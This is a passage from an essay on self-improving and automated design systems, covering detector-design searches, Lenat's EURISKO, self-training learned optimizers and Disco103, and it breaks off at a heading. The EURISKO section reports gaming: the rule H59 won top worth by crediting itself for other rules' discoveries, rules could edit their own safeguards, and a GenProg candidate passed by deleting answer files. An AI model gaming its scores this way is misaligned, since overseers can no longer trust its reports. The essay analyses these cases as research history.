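Gravitational waves are ripples in space-time, produced, for example, when two black holes collide. The American observatory LIGO, which first detected one in 2015, splits a laser beam between two perpendicular arms four kilometres long and compares the light when it returns. A passing wave changes the length of one arm relative to the other by less than the width of a proton.

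In *Digital Discovery of interferometric Gravitational Wave Detectors* (2023, published in *Physical Review X* in 2025), Krenn, Drori and Adhikari searched for more sensitive arrangements of lasers, mirrors and beamsplitters, which divide a beam in two. They estimate that ten optical elements allow more than 100 million layouts, not counting the choices of mirror reflectivity and path length.

To make this space searchable, they represented each layout as a set of numbers. They began with a grid of cells, each usually containing a beamsplitter surrounded by four mirrors. A program can effectively remove a mirror by changing one number so that the mirror lets all the light through. A grid of three by three cells has up to 187 adjustable numbers, and one setting of a grid reproduces LIGO Voyager, a planned next-generation detector.

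Their search program, Urania, starts with a pool of thousands of designs, many of them random. It picks designs from the pool, favouring the better ones, and makes small random changes to them so that the search doesn't get stuck. It then uses the slope of the score to adjust each design towards higher sensitivity, with a method from 1970. Improved designs replace their originals. Another part of the program removes components that have no effect. Urania uses no neural network, though Krenn and colleagues call it AI. The search used about 1.5 million processor-hours, or roughly 170 years on a single processor.

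Finesse, a standard simulator of gravitational-wave detectors, scored each design by calculating its sensitivity at 100 frequencies. Designs lost points if their laser light would overload a mirror or the light sensor. When the researchers tested fewer frequencies, Urania found designs that were extremely sensitive at those frequencies and useless in between.

For a fair comparison, the researchers first tuned more than 50 of Voyager's settings for each frequency range, so any further improvement had to come from the layout.

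| Target | Frequencies | Largest computed gain over tuned Voyager |
|---|---|---|
| Black holes from the earliest stars | 10–30 Hz | 2.2 times |
| General-purpose detector | 20–5,000 Hz | 4.2 times |
| Supernovae | 200–1,000 Hz | 4.0 times |
| Aftermath of neutron-star mergers | 800–3,000 Hz | 5.3 times |

The average gains were smaller, at 1.6 times for supernovae and 4.1 times for the aftermath of neutron-star mergers. But a detector with four times the range covers about 64 times the volume of space. Krenn and colleagues therefore calculate that the merger design could observe nearly 70 times as many events. The project's web page, Caltech Experimental Gravity's *Generative Optical Design*, puts it at about 50 times.

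The researchers calculated these results but did not build the detectors. The gains in the table leave out thermal noise, the jitter that heat causes in the mirrors. When the researchers calculated this noise for simplified versions of three designs, they found it "unacceptably high" and had to optimise them again with longer light paths. Even then, the general-purpose detector would need better mirror coatings to deliver its full gain at low frequencies.

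In Quanta Magazine's *AI Comes Up With Bizarre Physics Experiments. But They Work*, Rana Adhikari, who led LIGO's optimization team in the mid-2000s, gave a much smaller figure for the existing observatory. He thought LIGO might have been 10 to 15% more sensitive all along if its designers had known what the search found.

### Three explained detectors and a zoo of others

Adhikari told Quanta that the first designs were "really not comprehensible by people" and had no symmetry. The team first simplified them by setting each mirror or beamsplitter to let through as much or as little light as possible, and keeping the change if it barely affected sensitivity. This usually removed most of the lasers. Much of the original complexity did nothing useful, like the 68 cells that Thompson could clamp.

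Krenn and colleagues then explained three of the best designs: one for general use, one for supernovae and one for neutron-star mergers. Nearly all the designs they studied feed laser light into the two arms from the side, whereas LIGO feeds in a single beam and splits it at the corner. The general-purpose design needs two 36-watt lasers where Voyager needs one of 152 watts. When the researchers replaced the side-fed lasers with Voyager's arrangement, the detector responded to gravitational waves in the same way, so feeding light from the side did not account for the extra sensitivity.

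In the supernova design, the signal passes through a small cavity between two 10-gram mirrors, which are light enough for the laser beam to move. To find out what this movement contributed, the researchers gave every mirror infinite mass in the simulation, so that light could not move them. They found that the movement amplified the signal about a thousandfold but increased the noise only slightly. They recognised this as a new form of the optical spring, a known effect in which the pressure of light acts on a mirror like a spring.

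Quanta reports that one detector design took months to understand. It sent the light around an extra three-kilometre loop before detection. The team concluded that the loop probably used a noise-reduction principle that Russian physicists had worked out decades earlier but nobody had tried in an experiment.

The merger design was the least intuitive of the three. The researchers accepted half the original sensitivity to make it simple enough to explain.

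The researchers published all the successful designs in an online Gravitational Wave Detector Zoo. The paper gives the total as 50 in some places and 59 in others, but either way, with three explained in detail, most remain unexplained. According to the Max Planck Institute for the Science of Light's *AI finds new ways to observe the most extreme events*, many of the tricks are "still completely alien" to the researchers. They evidently looked at some of these tricks and could not understand them, but other designs may be unexplained only because nobody has yet spent a few months studying them.

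Another of Krenn's projects shows that people can come to fully understand a puzzling design found by computer. His student Sören Arlt used a similar search to find a way of entangling two particles of light that had never interacted. Krenn thought the result must be wrong, because it looked nothing like the known experiment. A mathematical analysis showed that the design, which used ideas from another area of optics, should work. A team in China successfully built it in 2024.

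### Computing what a design does and explaining its form

People know the physics that governs both the radio chips and the detectors, and they can calculate how a design should behave before anyone builds it. They may still not know what each feature contributes or why the design works better than others.

A simulator, like the meter in the dial example, gives scores without revealing the rule behind them. It can show what happens if someone moves a particular mirror, but an explanation would also let us predict the effects of many changes that nobody has tried.

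Some features may serve no purpose. A square of metal on a radio chip may be there only because a random change added it and it did no harm.

Calculating a design's behaviour is enough for many purposes, but only if the calculation includes every effect that matters. An explanation of how the design works helps people notice effects that were left out. The physicists knew that a short cavity confines light to a small spot on each mirror, which makes thermal noise worse. Anyone who understood that a design relied on such a cavity would have known to check the thermal noise.

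A good simulator also makes a design easier to explain. The physicists could easily give a simulated mirror infinite mass, but Thompson and Layzell could not switch off the stray capacitance in their chip to see whether it was storing the length of a pulse.

These cases support premise 2, because selecting for performance again produced designs that experts struggled to follow. They also show that people can steer a search towards designs that are easier to understand, as with Urania's simplification routine, though these designs sometimes perform worse.

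### Improving the search as well as the detector

Neither original system supports premise 3, because neither redesigns its own search program. Two later detector-design projects came closer by changing part of the search.

In *Neural surrogates for designing gravitational wave detectors* (2025), Ruiz-Gonzalez, Arlt and colleagues trained a neural network to imitate the simulator Finesse, using a million random designs, fewer than 5% of which were feasible. They used the network to search for better designs, checked these with Finesse and added the results to the training data. After five rounds, which took about 26 hours for the largest grid, their best design was more than a hundred times as sensitive as any that direct optimization had found in five days.

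They call this "a virtuous cycle of self-improvement", and in a limited sense they are right. The network guides the search, so as the network improves, later designs come from a better search. The network's weights are hard to interpret, but its job is clear, and researchers can check any of its predictions with Finesse. However, the training procedure and the network's structure never change. Ruiz-Gonzalez and colleagues also used few kinds of components and fixed the layouts in advance, which they say left the method "limited to rediscovery and prone to stagnation".

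Feng, Ni and colleagues (2026), in *ADAPT for Science*, had AI agents rewrite the search procedure itself, improving both how it chooses a starting design and how it then adjusts that design. The researchers tested the result on eight new detector layouts, measuring loss, which is lower for better detectors. Adam, a standard optimization method, reached an average loss of 0.776. The new way of choosing a starting design accounted for most of the improvement, lowering the loss to 0.256, and the agents' changes to Adam lowered it further to 0.204.

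The rewritten method is easy to understand, which shows that an improver can get better without becoming opaque. It is still Adam, but it relies less on the direction of earlier steps, rejects invalid numbers and multiplies each step by 0.05 + 0.95*r*², where *r* is the fraction of the time budget remaining. Steps are full size at the start, about 29% of that halfway through and 5% at the end, so the search makes large changes early and only fine adjustments near the deadline.

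But the language models behind the agents, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, did not change. They wrote a better search procedure, which designed better detectors, and neither improvement made the models better at writing the next procedure.

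## EURISKO, a program that rewrote its own rules

About fifty years before those agents rewrote the detector search, Douglas Lenat, a computer scientist at Stanford University, began work on EURISKO, a program meant to get better at improving itself. It followed rules of thumb and could change them, including the ones it used for changing rules.

### How AM ran out of discoveries

Lenat first built a program called AM (Automated Mathematician), which he described in his doctoral thesis, *AM* (1976). AM started with 115 concepts from set theory (the mathematics of collections) and a few hundred rules of thumb, which Lenat called heuristics. These included looking for examples of a new concept and considering extreme cases. AM altered and combined its concepts and used its rules to rate the results. It arrived at addition, multiplication and prime numbers, all long known to mathematicians.

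*Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own* (1984), by the journalist George Johnson, reports that the share of AM's concepts that were good fell from 62.5% to less than 10% after the first 200 or so. AM began defining concepts such as numbers that are both odd and even. Lenat thought his rules suited sets but not the arithmetic AM had reached. He added some new rules by hand, which helped slightly, and then set out to build a program that would find its own rules.

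### Records, slots and agendas

Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983) describes a program that stored each concept as a record with named entries called slots. The record for an energy gun, a weapon in a war game, had slots for what kind of thing it was, what damage it did and how it could serve as a defence. Each kind of slot had its own record too, so the program could also change how its records were structured.

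Each record's worth was a number from 0 to 1,000. The energy gun's record had two worth ratings, both starting at 500. One measured how useful the gun was on a ship, and it fell to 100 after simulated battles showed that thick armour made ships immune to it. The other measured how useful the record had been to EURISKO, and it fell to 400 after the program spent time comparing the gun with other weapons and gained little from the comparison.

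EURISKO kept a list of proposed tasks, called an agenda, for each topic and ranked the tasks by the reasons for doing them. It chose a topic, took the highest-ranked task, ran the rules that might help with it, and recorded what the rules achieved and how long they took. If a task failed, EURISKO usually put it back on the agenda, often with new tasks that might make it succeed next time.

The rules were records as well. A rule for generalising useful operations could therefore work on another rule just as it worked on multiplication.

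### How one rule changed another

Lenat describes what happened to a rule he labels H12:

1. EURISKO had used H12 many times. Another rule recommended generalising any operation with a long record of success, so a task to generalise H12 went onto an agenda.
2. When the task came up, a further rule looked at H12's quick test of whether it might be relevant. The test joined its conditions with AND, so all of them had to hold. EURISKO made a copy of H12 with OR in place of AND, so that one condition was enough.
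3. The copy passed its quick test much more often, but it turned out to be truly relevant no more often than H12. EURISKO deleted it.
4. EURISKO then wrote several new rules, each of which would have prevented the mistake. One was never to replace AND with OR in a rule's conditions. Another was never to generalise a rule's quick test at all.
5. Most of these rules were probably too sweeping, so EURISKO followed each of them only some of the time and kept track of the results. It permanently kept the first and a variant of the second.

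The two new rules changed EURISKO's own improver, because later attempts to alter rules had to get past them. The change was small, though, and only helped the program avoid one kind of bad edit.

Changes like this also took a lot of work to test. Lenat found that testing a rule took roughly ten times as much effort as testing an ordinary concept, because the program might have to create and test a dozen concepts to see whether the rule helped. The adjustable step size in the dial example has the same drawback.

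Lenat's colleague Russell Greiner (1981) wrote in *Overview of EURISKO* that the larger ambition was for the program to generate new control procedures as well as new rules. Lenat stored EURISKO's main loop as records so that the program could edit it. He reported that such edits had "always resulted in bugs".

### The fleet tournaments of 1981 and 1982

EURISKO's best-known results come from Traveller, a science-fiction war game. For its national tournament, each player designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, following more than a hundred pages of rules. A ship had about 50 adjustable features and a fleet could have up to 100 ships, so trying every design was impossible. The battles required little tactical skill, and the better-designed fleet usually won.

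Lenat entered 146 records describing the game, along with a conventional fleet of twenty large ships. EURISKO altered the fleet, simulated a battle between two versions and looked for differences between the winner and the loser. It drafted several rules that could each account for the win and checked them against earlier battles. If more than one rule survived, it designed new fleets that followed one and broke the others. The surviving rules limited which changes it tried next. The most general rule was to choose a nearly extreme design.

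The final fleet had 96 ships, most of them slow, heavily armoured and equipped with many small weapons. Nearly all the other entrants brought about twenty ships, each with one enormous gun. In a typical battle, the first exchange of fire left EURISKO with 81 ships and its opponent with 15. After the fourth, EURISKO had 46 and its opponent had one. The fleet won the tournament in July 1981, and most of its opponents resigned early.

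Lenat could explain why the odd features worked. Many exploited gaps in the game's rules. For instance, a hit on a ship's crew cut the crew to the next lower power of ten, so EURISKO designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101. The first hit left 100 on board, which was still enough for the ship to fight as before.

The organisers changed the rules for 1982. Lenat told Johnson that the final version came out only a week or so before the tournament, which would have been too late for him the first time. But EURISKO still had the general rules it had learned about the game, including the advice to go nearly to extremes, and its new fleet won too. This is the best sign that those learned rules made it a better designer, though Lenat doesn't report running EURISKO without them for comparison.

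Lenat also did a lot of the work himself. Each morning he read the night's results, deleted rules he considered wrong and rewarded "those he understood and liked". He gave himself about 60% of the credit for the win and EURISKO 40%, and said neither could have won alone. A similar but less extreme fleet came second in 1981, so other players could apparently come up with the basic idea themselves.

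In his 1983 paper Lenat was looking forward to a third tournament. He later told Johnson that the organisers had threatened to end the event if he entered and won again, so he stayed away.

### Results in other subjects

Lenat also applied EURISKO to a simulation of animals that compete and breed. He reports that random mutations produced almost no progress, but that progress was rapid once learned rules guided the mutations. The rules linked changes that worked well together, so a single offspring might have thicker fur, more fat and smaller ears. Thompson's search for a tone circuit did not learn any rules like these.

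Another project looked for three-dimensional electronic circuits. In *Heuristic Search for New Microcircuit Structures*, Lenat, Sutherland and Gibbons report "some novel designs and design rules". One small device performed two logical operations at once. Only about one in 500 plausible candidates was interesting, and the search took around ten times as many hours as the fleets did. Johnson mentions a less practical find, a memory cell that would work most efficiently on a Möbius strip (a loop with a half twist).

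In mathematics, EURISKO considered about a thousand new concepts in 500 hours and produced 200 interesting ones, including 11 valuable rules and 7 useful kinds of slot. None of the rules was both powerful and specific to the mathematics EURISKO was exploring, and AM had stalled because it lacked such rules.

Lenat also gave EURISKO records for 200 common functions in Lisp, the programming language he used. The program found that one test of whether two things are the same was a stricter and often faster version of another, and it began swapping the two in its own code. Some swaps improved the code, but most were useless or introduced bugs.

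### The rule that took credit for other rules' work

One of the first rules that EURISKO created, H59, quickly reached a worth of 999. Lenat and his colleagues read it and at first could not see what was so good about it. They watched it run and found that it did nothing except add its own name to the list of discoverers whenever a new conjecture had a high worth.

H59 resembles the GenProg candidate that got full marks by deleting the answer files, but it was harder to guard against because EURISKO's rules could edit any of the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat added. He finally put a small part of the code where the rules could not change it, which meant that only people could improve that part.

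Another rule was to delete all machine-made rules. That rule was itself machine-made, so it was one of the first EURISKO deleted, which ended the problem.

H59 puzzled Lenat's group until they watched it work, but EURISKO's rules generally remained readable, partly because they consisted of short entries in slots with descriptive names and partly because Lenat rewarded the rules he understood. EURISKO is therefore a poor test of premise 2, which concerns selection on performance alone. It does show that a program can modify its own improver without becoming opaque, at least when a person reviews the results every morning and discards some of them.

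### Why useful changes became rare

*Why AM and Eurisko Appear to Work* (Lenat and Brown, 1984) attributes AM's success to a close match between its notation and its subject. AM defined each concept by a short Lisp program that tested whether something was an example of it. The program for "set of sets" checked that something was a set whose members were all sets. If AM replaced "set" with "list" throughout, it got a test for lists of lists, which is also a sensible concept. Lisp has deep roots in mathematics, so small changes to short Lisp programs often produce meaningful mathematics. Lenat wrote that this made AM's success look much more like "a fluke".

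As AM built on its own discoveries, its definitions grew from a couple of lines to half a page. After that, the same kinds of edits rarely produced anything useful.

At first, EURISKO's changes to its own rules rarely worked. Lenat had given each rule just two main slots, IF and THEN, and some of these held more than a page of Lisp. Lisp is not specially suited to expressing rules of thumb, and changing a few words in a page of code nearly always made the rule useless or worse. Over six years, his group divided the two slots into dozens of specialised ones. For example, many rules ended by printing a message, so printing got its own slot. The average entry shrank from 60 lines to 3, and EURISKO's edits began to yield good rules.

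So people made the most important improvement to EURISKO's improver. The program did learn to add new kinds of slot, about one for every seven rules it found, and Lenat thought its edits would stop being useful unless it kept doing so. Ken Haase argued in *Discovery Systems* (1987) that discovery programs in general must be able to use the concepts they discover as inputs to the same discovery process, which AM could no longer do with its half-page definitions.

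In 1983 Lenat believed that EURISKO had largely overcome the difficulty, but his paper doesn't describe a run in which better rules kept leading to better rules. In the Traveller work, EURISKO ran out of things to try, and after some days it merged the shrunken agenda back into its general list for games. Lenat's next large project was Cyc, a store of knowledge for computers. The Lisp programmer White_Flame writes in *Doug Lenat's source code for AM and EURISKO*, an online account, that Lenat originally intended Cyc to assist EURISKO's discovery engine.

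### The critics and the recovered code

In *AM*, Ritchie and Hanna (1984) complain that AM's techniques were "somewhat obscure in spite of the impressive performance". In notes that seem to answer this critique, Lenat (1982) concedes that in one sense AM had about 150 rules, not the 243 he had listed. He also agrees that the obscure parts, which wrote and tested tiny Lisp programs, were central to how it worked. In his 1983 paper he goes further and says that AM's discovery of arithmetic means little, because he had supplied the program with a type of collection that allows repeated members, which is the natural way to represent the numbers in a sum.

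Tom Dietterich, a computer scientist at Oregon State University, calls AM a "methodological failure" because nobody did follow-up studies to find out why it succeeded and failed. Haase is kinder, pointing out that most AI researchers of the time never went back to explain their programs. The explanation based on notation is persuasive, but Lenat admits that using such criteria to explain his own programs is circular, because he derived the criteria from those programs.

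Outsiders had even less chance to check EURISKO, because Lenat kept its source code private. Only he could judge how much of the design work the program had done. The tournament wins are not in much doubt, because rivals and organisers saw them, and Traveller players still recall them in an online thread called *Eurisko lives*.

In November 2023, after Lenat's death, White_Flame found the code for AM and EURISKO, and files on Traveller, in a public archive of old Stanford computer files. A password had protected the code and files while Lenat was alive. Another programmer has since run EURISKO with almost no changes, and seveno4's *EURISKO* gives instructions for doing the same.

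The recovered program runs, but seveno4 reports no attempt to repeat Lenat's results. The archive holds files from Lenat's time at Stanford, whereas the fleet designs came from runs on Xerox machines, so the recovered version may not be the one that won. Nobody can repeat the choices Lenat made each morning, either. A more useful test would be to run EURISKO on the 1981 rules without anyone making such choices and see how far it gets.

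## Learning algorithms that train themselves

Lenat had to weed out EURISKO's bad rules. Forty years later, a group at Google left that job to software. In *Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers*, Metz, Freeman and colleagues (2021) let ten untrained neural networks train one another for ten days. The networks' only purpose was to train neural networks well, so the experiment comes very close to the argument's starting point, a narrow system whose task is to produce a better version of itself.

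### From gradient descent to a learned optimizer

An optimizer is the rule that adjusts a network's weights during training. For every weight, the training procedure calculates a gradient, which measures how steeply the network's error, or loss, rises as that weight increases. The simplest optimizer, gradient descent, moves each weight a short way in the opposite direction:

new weight = old weight − α × gradient

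Engineers choose the learning rate, α, which affects whether a weight approaches its best value and how quickly. Suppose a single weight *x* has loss *x*², so the gradient is 2*x* and the best value is 0. Starting from 10 with α = 0.1, the weight moves to 8, then 6.4, then 5.12, and continues towards 0. With α = 1.1, it moves to −12, then 14.4, and gets further from 0 at every step. With α = 0.001, it takes about 350 steps to get halfway to 0.

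Most optimizers in use also store information about earlier gradients. Momentum keeps a running total in which older gradients count for less, and it moves the weight by that total, so the steps get longer while the gradients keep the same sign. Adam, the method that AI agents rewrote for the detector search, also takes smaller steps for weights whose gradients have been large.

Maheswaranathan, Sussillo and colleagues (2020), in *Reverse engineering learned optimizers reveals known and novel mechanisms*, write all such optimizers in the same form:

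new memory = *F*(old memory, gradient)
new weight = old weight + *w* · new memory

Here *w* is a list of numbers that turns the memory into a step. For momentum, the memory is one number and *F* is a line of arithmetic. In a learned optimizer, *F* is a small neural network and the memory is a longer list of numbers. The same small network handles each weight separately, so it can train networks much larger than itself.

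But a learned optimizer has weights of its own, and these need training too. The usual procedure runs the optimizer on a practice task for a number of steps, checks how well it did and adjusts its weights so that it does better next time. Researchers had relied on a hand-designed optimizer such as Adam to make those adjustments. In *Tasks, stability, architecture, and compute* (2020), Metz's group had instead used a finished learned optimizer to train new ones from scratch, which they compared to a compiler that can compile its own source code. But they had still used a hand-designed optimizer to train the finished one.

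### Ten optimizers that trained one another

In the 2021 experiment, Metz's group used no hand-designed optimizer at any stage. The training had three layers:

1. A learned optimizer trained ordinary networks on a wide range of tasks, including classifying images and modelling language.
2. Another learned optimizer from the same population adjusted the first one's weights, so that it would train those networks better.
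3. A selection procedure compared members of the population and decided which to keep.

All ten optimizers started with random weights, and the software randomly assigned which would train which. About every three hours, it picked two of them, tested both on 100 tasks and kept the better one's weights and trainer. Half the time, it then assigned a different trainer at random.

Keeping the winner's trainer was sensible because it let an optimizer survive for having trained a good one. Selection therefore rewarded an optimizer's own results on the tasks and, to some extent, its skill at improving other optimizers.

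At first the optimizers learned slowly or diverged, as the weight in the example does when α is 1.1. After some days they matched Adam with one learning rate for every task. Training then sped up because better optimizers were now doing it. By the end they outperformed Adam even when the researchers had tuned its learning rate separately for each task. Metz and colleagues call this process a positive feedback loop, and describe their system as one of the first to speed up its own learning by training itself.

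Premise 3, that a better version is also a better improver, therefore held for at least part of the ten days. It held because doing the task and improving the system require nearly the same skill. An optimizer is itself a network with weights to train, so a rule that trains many kinds of network well can probably train an optimizer too.

The experiment has several limits, though:

- **Familiar tasks.** The optimizers beat tuned Adam on the kinds of task they had trained on. The paper gives no results for other kinds.
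- **No comparison run.** Metz and colleagues don't report what happened when Adam trained the same optimizers, so we can't tell whether training themselves was faster than the ordinary method, or how much of the speed-up came from the feedback.
- **Fixed parts.** Only the weights and a few settings changed. People chose the structure of the network, the tasks, the way of calculating gradients and the selection procedure. The population could find the best weights for that structure, but it could not design a better one.
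- **Cost.** The cluster had 500,000 processor cores. Ten days at full use would take a single core nearly 14,000 years.

Learned optimizers have since become better at unfamiliar tasks. *Celo2* (2026) reports that VeLO, the strongest earlier one, improved significantly on Adam, but that the gains did not carry over to language models with billions of weights. The Celo2 optimizer works on a model with 1.3 billion weights. *Lightweight and Versatile Learned Optimization by Recombination of Gradient History* (2026) describes an optimizer that was trained on runs of only 160 steps and still worked over 100,000 steps on language tasks that were not part of its training.

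Hand-designed optimizers have also improved. *Efficient Long-Horizon Learning for Learned Optimization* (2026) describes a retrained version of Celo2 that beat a well-tuned variant of Adam on every task, but Muon, a newer hand-designed optimizer, reached the lowest loss on language models. The retraining also used a hand-designed optimizer as an "expert", and Muon worked best in that role. These advances came from people redesigning the optimizers and how they are trained, not from leaving a population of optimizers to train itself for longer.

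### Self-training without gradients

Lange, Schaul and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Evolution Strategies via Meta-Black-Box Optimization*, built a self-training system that needs no gradients, only scores. They started from a family of methods called evolution strategies. Such a method samples candidate designs around a centre, scores them and moves the centre towards the better ones:

new centre = (1 − α) × old centre + α × (*w*₁*x*₁ + *w*₂*x*₂ + … )

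Each *x* is a candidate and each *w* is its share of the influence, with the shares adding up to 1. A traditional rule might give equal shares to the best half of the candidates and nothing to the rest. Lange and colleagues let a neural network set the shares based on how far each candidate's score is from the average, where it ranks, and whether it beats the best score so far. The learned rule usually has fewer than 500 adjustable numbers.

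To make the rule train itself, they started with random numbers and repeated two steps. First, the current rule ran a search for better versions of itself, scoring each by how well it solved a set of practice problems. Then, if a version beat the current rule, it replaced that rule in running the search, and the software widened the search again around the new rule. At first this amounted to guessing at random and keeping the best guess, much like the dial search. Later generations searched better because the rule running the search had improved.

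The self-training produced a rule that transferred from simple mathematical functions to controlling simulated robots. Lange and colleagues also had a finished rule run the search without being replaced. It raised the score on the practice problems fastest, but the new rule it produced did badly on the robots. They speculate that self-training prevents this overspecialization because a rule that must also keep improving itself can't adapt only to the practice problems. A standard hand-designed search also produced rules that transferred well, so self-training wasn't essential.

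### What researchers found inside

A learned optimizer is a list of numbers, and Metz and colleagues did not try to explain the ones that had trained themselves. But several members of the same group also contributed to a study by Maheswaranathan and colleagues that examined how four other learned optimizers work.

Each of the four learned optimizers had trained on one kind of problem. The simplest was fitting a linear formula to data, and the hardest was training a network of 82,250 weights to recognise handwritten digits. Each outperformed three hand-designed optimizers, including Adam, on its own kind of problem, even after the researchers had tried 2,500 combinations of settings to tune the hand-designed ones for each problem.

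The first of the researchers' two main methods was to hold the optimizer's memory fixed, feed in a range of gradients and plot the resulting change to a weight. For gradient descent, the plot is a straight line whose slope depends on the learning rate. Momentum shifts the whole line up or down. These plots let the researchers compare a learned optimizer with familiar ones without knowing what any number in its memory meant.

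In the second, they searched for resting states, where the memory stops changing if the gradient stays the same. Close to a resting state, even a complicated network behaves almost like a simple linear formula, which mathematicians have good tools for analysing. This is how they found that one of the optimizers used a single direction in its memory as momentum.

| Mechanism | What it does | How the learned optimizers produced it |
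|---|---|---|
| Momentum | Keeps a weight moving in the direction of recent steps | Part of the memory stored a fading total of past gradients |
| Gradient clipping | Stops one huge gradient from causing a huge step | The size of the step levelled off as gradients grew |
| Learning-rate schedule | Changes the size of the steps as training goes on | The memory began away from its resting state and drifted towards it, changing the step size on the way |
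| Learning-rate adaptation | Takes smaller steps after large gradients | Large gradients pulled the memory towards states in which it responded less to any gradient |

Engineers already used all four techniques, but the learned optimizers adapted their learning rates in a new way. A hand-designed optimizer usually adapts its learning rate by keeping a record of how large recent gradients have been. In the learned optimizers, the memory settled into a different state for each size of gradient, and together these states formed an S-shaped curve. A run of large gradients moved the memory towards one end of the curve, where the steps were smaller.

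The optimizer that trained the digit network also used different learning rates for different layers. Maheswaranathan and colleagues warn that this is only a correlation, since the optimizer might be responding to something else that differs between layers.

This functional decomposition is incomplete. The researchers could identify parts of an optimizer's behaviour and say what each was for, but they wrote that they "still lack a holistic picture of how these are stitched together". They suggested that someone might condense the mechanisms into a compact optimizer. A later study, *Investigation into the Training Dynamics of Learned Optimizers* (2023), found that learned optimizers differed clearly from gradient descent and Adam but had similarities to Lion, a new optimizer at the time.

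Lange and colleagues did manage to condense theirs. They first replaced parts of the learned rule with fixed values. Fixing the learning rates barely hurt its performance, so most of its skill lay in how it shared out influence among the candidates. They then plotted each candidate's share against its rank, and found that a short formula came close:

share = softmax(20 × [1 − sigmoid(12.5 × (rank ÷ *N* − 0.5))])

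*N* is the number of candidates. The sigmoid function converts any number to one between 0 and 1, and softmax turns a list of numbers into positive shares that add up to 1. A candidate a quarter of the way down the ranking gets about 45% as much influence as the best one, and a candidate in the middle gets about one twenty-thousandth as much. In effect, the rule averages the better candidates and ignores the worse half.

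A search that used the formula in place of the network performed about as well on the simulated robots. The formula accounts for most of the rule's success, but it omits the network's ability to switch to copying the single best candidate. Lange and colleagues derived the formula from a rule that a hand-designed search had trained. The self-trained rule has the same structure, so the same methods should work on it, although they don't report trying them.

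So the evidence that self-training produces designs nobody can explain is weak. Researchers have explained a good deal about small learned optimizers whenever they tried, but as far as these papers show, nobody has tried to explain the self-trained ones. A self-trained optimizer that handles a wide range of tasks could still be much harder to explain than one that handles a single task.

### A discovered rule for reinforcement learning

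In reinforcement learning, an agent learns by acting and receiving rewards. Human experts normally write the rule that updates the agent's weights from this experience. Most such rules have the agent predict how much reward it will collect and correct the prediction as rewards arrive. *Discovering Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (2020) called it an open question whether an automated search could find alternatives to basic ideas like this one.

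Several of the same researchers later ran a much larger search. Oh, Kemaev and colleagues (2025), in *disco rl*, the web page for a study they published in *Nature*, describe a learning rule stored in a neural network called the meta-network. It works as follows:

1. An agent chooses actions in a game. It also produces a list of extra predictions to which nobody has given a meaning.
2. The meta-network takes in the agent's actions, rewards and predictions. It calculates targets for what the agent should do and predict.
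3. The agent adjusts its weights to get closer to those targets.
4. An outer training procedure works out how changing the meta-network would have affected the agents' rewards, and adjusts it accordingly.

The meta-network starts out random, so its targets are useless at first. The extra predictions gain meaning only because some ways of using them help agents learn. The first finished rule, Disco57, came from 57 Atari video games. The researchers then added harder environments and produced a second rule, Disco103. Discovering Disco103 took 60 hours on 2,048 specialised processor cores, according to *GREMLIN* (Gaspard, 2026), a small-scale rerun of the method.

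Oh and colleagues report that their rules matched or beat the best existing ones on several difficult benchmarks, including games that weren't used to discover the rules, such as NetHack, a dungeon game, and Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes. The rules also improved as the researchers used more varied games to discover them.

Gaspard got more mixed results from Disco103. It beat DQN, a hand-designed algorithm from 2015, on two of six games and lost on the other four. On Q\*bert its agents averaged 874 points to DQN's 409, but on Breakout they averaged 1.6 to DQN's 9.2. The agents in this test were small and had only 4 million decisions to learn from, against 200 million steps in the original evaluation, so the results don't refute the published ones, but they suggest that the rule isn't better under all conditions.

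Disco103 is a discovered rule that trains agents to play games, but it doesn't train itself. An outer procedure that people designed trains its meta-network and stays the same throughout. The smaller experiments by Metz and by Lange went further toward self-training. Disco103 is more useful as evidence about opacity, because it is powerful and several groups have tried to find out what it does.

Oh and colleagues found that the extra predictions carried information about events in the fairly near future. Some signaled large rewards, and others signaled how random the agent's choices were about to become. These findings don't fully explain how the meta-network uses that information.

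Luo (2026) pointed out in *Self-discovering RL in the Era of Experience* that this analysis covered the earlier Disco57. Disco103 also has a memory that accumulates over an agent's whole training, and Luo wrote that it was "entirely unknown" how Disco103 uses it. To find out, Luo interfered with the memory, much as Thompson clamped the cells of his circuit.

In Catch, a simple game where a paddle catches a falling ball, Luo multiplied every reward by the same number. With the memory working normally, agents learned to play well at every scale from a thousandth of the usual reward to a thousand times as much. When Luo reset the memory to zero after each update, the agents played well only when rewards were at the usual size or larger. The memory therefore helps the rule work when rewards are very small.

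Luo also transplanted memories between agents. When an agent with tiny rewards received the memory of one trained on huge rewards, and that memory could still change, the agent scored about 0.53, where 1 is perfect play. When Luo kept resetting the memory to the transplanted version, the score fell to 0.02.

These experiments establish one effect of the memory in one kind of game. In a simplified version of Breakout, resetting the memory did not narrow the range of rewards the agents could handle. Luo's work also doesn't show which calculations inside the network produce the effect. Disco103 is still partly opaque, but outsiders have begun to explain it using only its published weights.

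Some of Disco103's behaviour appears in conditions that its makers did not select for. *From Single-Agent Self-Discovery to Multi-Agent Adaptation* (2026) compares it with a hand-designed algorithm when an agent's partners are also learning. The two behaved differently, and 432 runs with varied settings did not remove the difference, so the researchers attribute it to the discovered rule itself. This is a milder case of a design having effects that the test used to select it did not measure.

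### Optimizers written as program code

A search can also store its optimizers as ordinary code, which makes them much easier to read. In *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent*, Yu, Gong and colleagues (2026) used two AI agents to write optimizers in Python. The first agent edited the optimizer's code. The second edited the first agent's instructions and could also edit its own. After each round, the software trained and scored the new optimizer, added it to a family tree of versions, and chose a version from the tree to build on next.

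Yu and colleagues report that after 100 rounds, the system had produced optimizers that beat the best human-made ones on three types of problem. People can read every change to the code and the instructions, but parts of the resulting optimizers are harder to read, because each contains a neural network, with weights set by training, that chooses how to run the search.

Because the second agent can edit itself, this process is self-improving, at least in form. But most of the improver's ability comes from a language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, whose weights stayed the same for all 100 rounds. The changes to the improver were in text that anyone could read, whereas those in the experiment by Metz and colleagues were in the networks' weights, which nobody could simply read.

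## AI companies that use their models to build the next ones

Yu and colleagues' system never replaced its language model, the most capable part of its improver. AI companies train a new model to replace theirs every few months, and the current model now writes much of the code and runs many of the experiments used to develop its successor. If the successor is better at this work, the improver has improved, as premise 3 requires.

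### AlphaEvolve and the code that trains models

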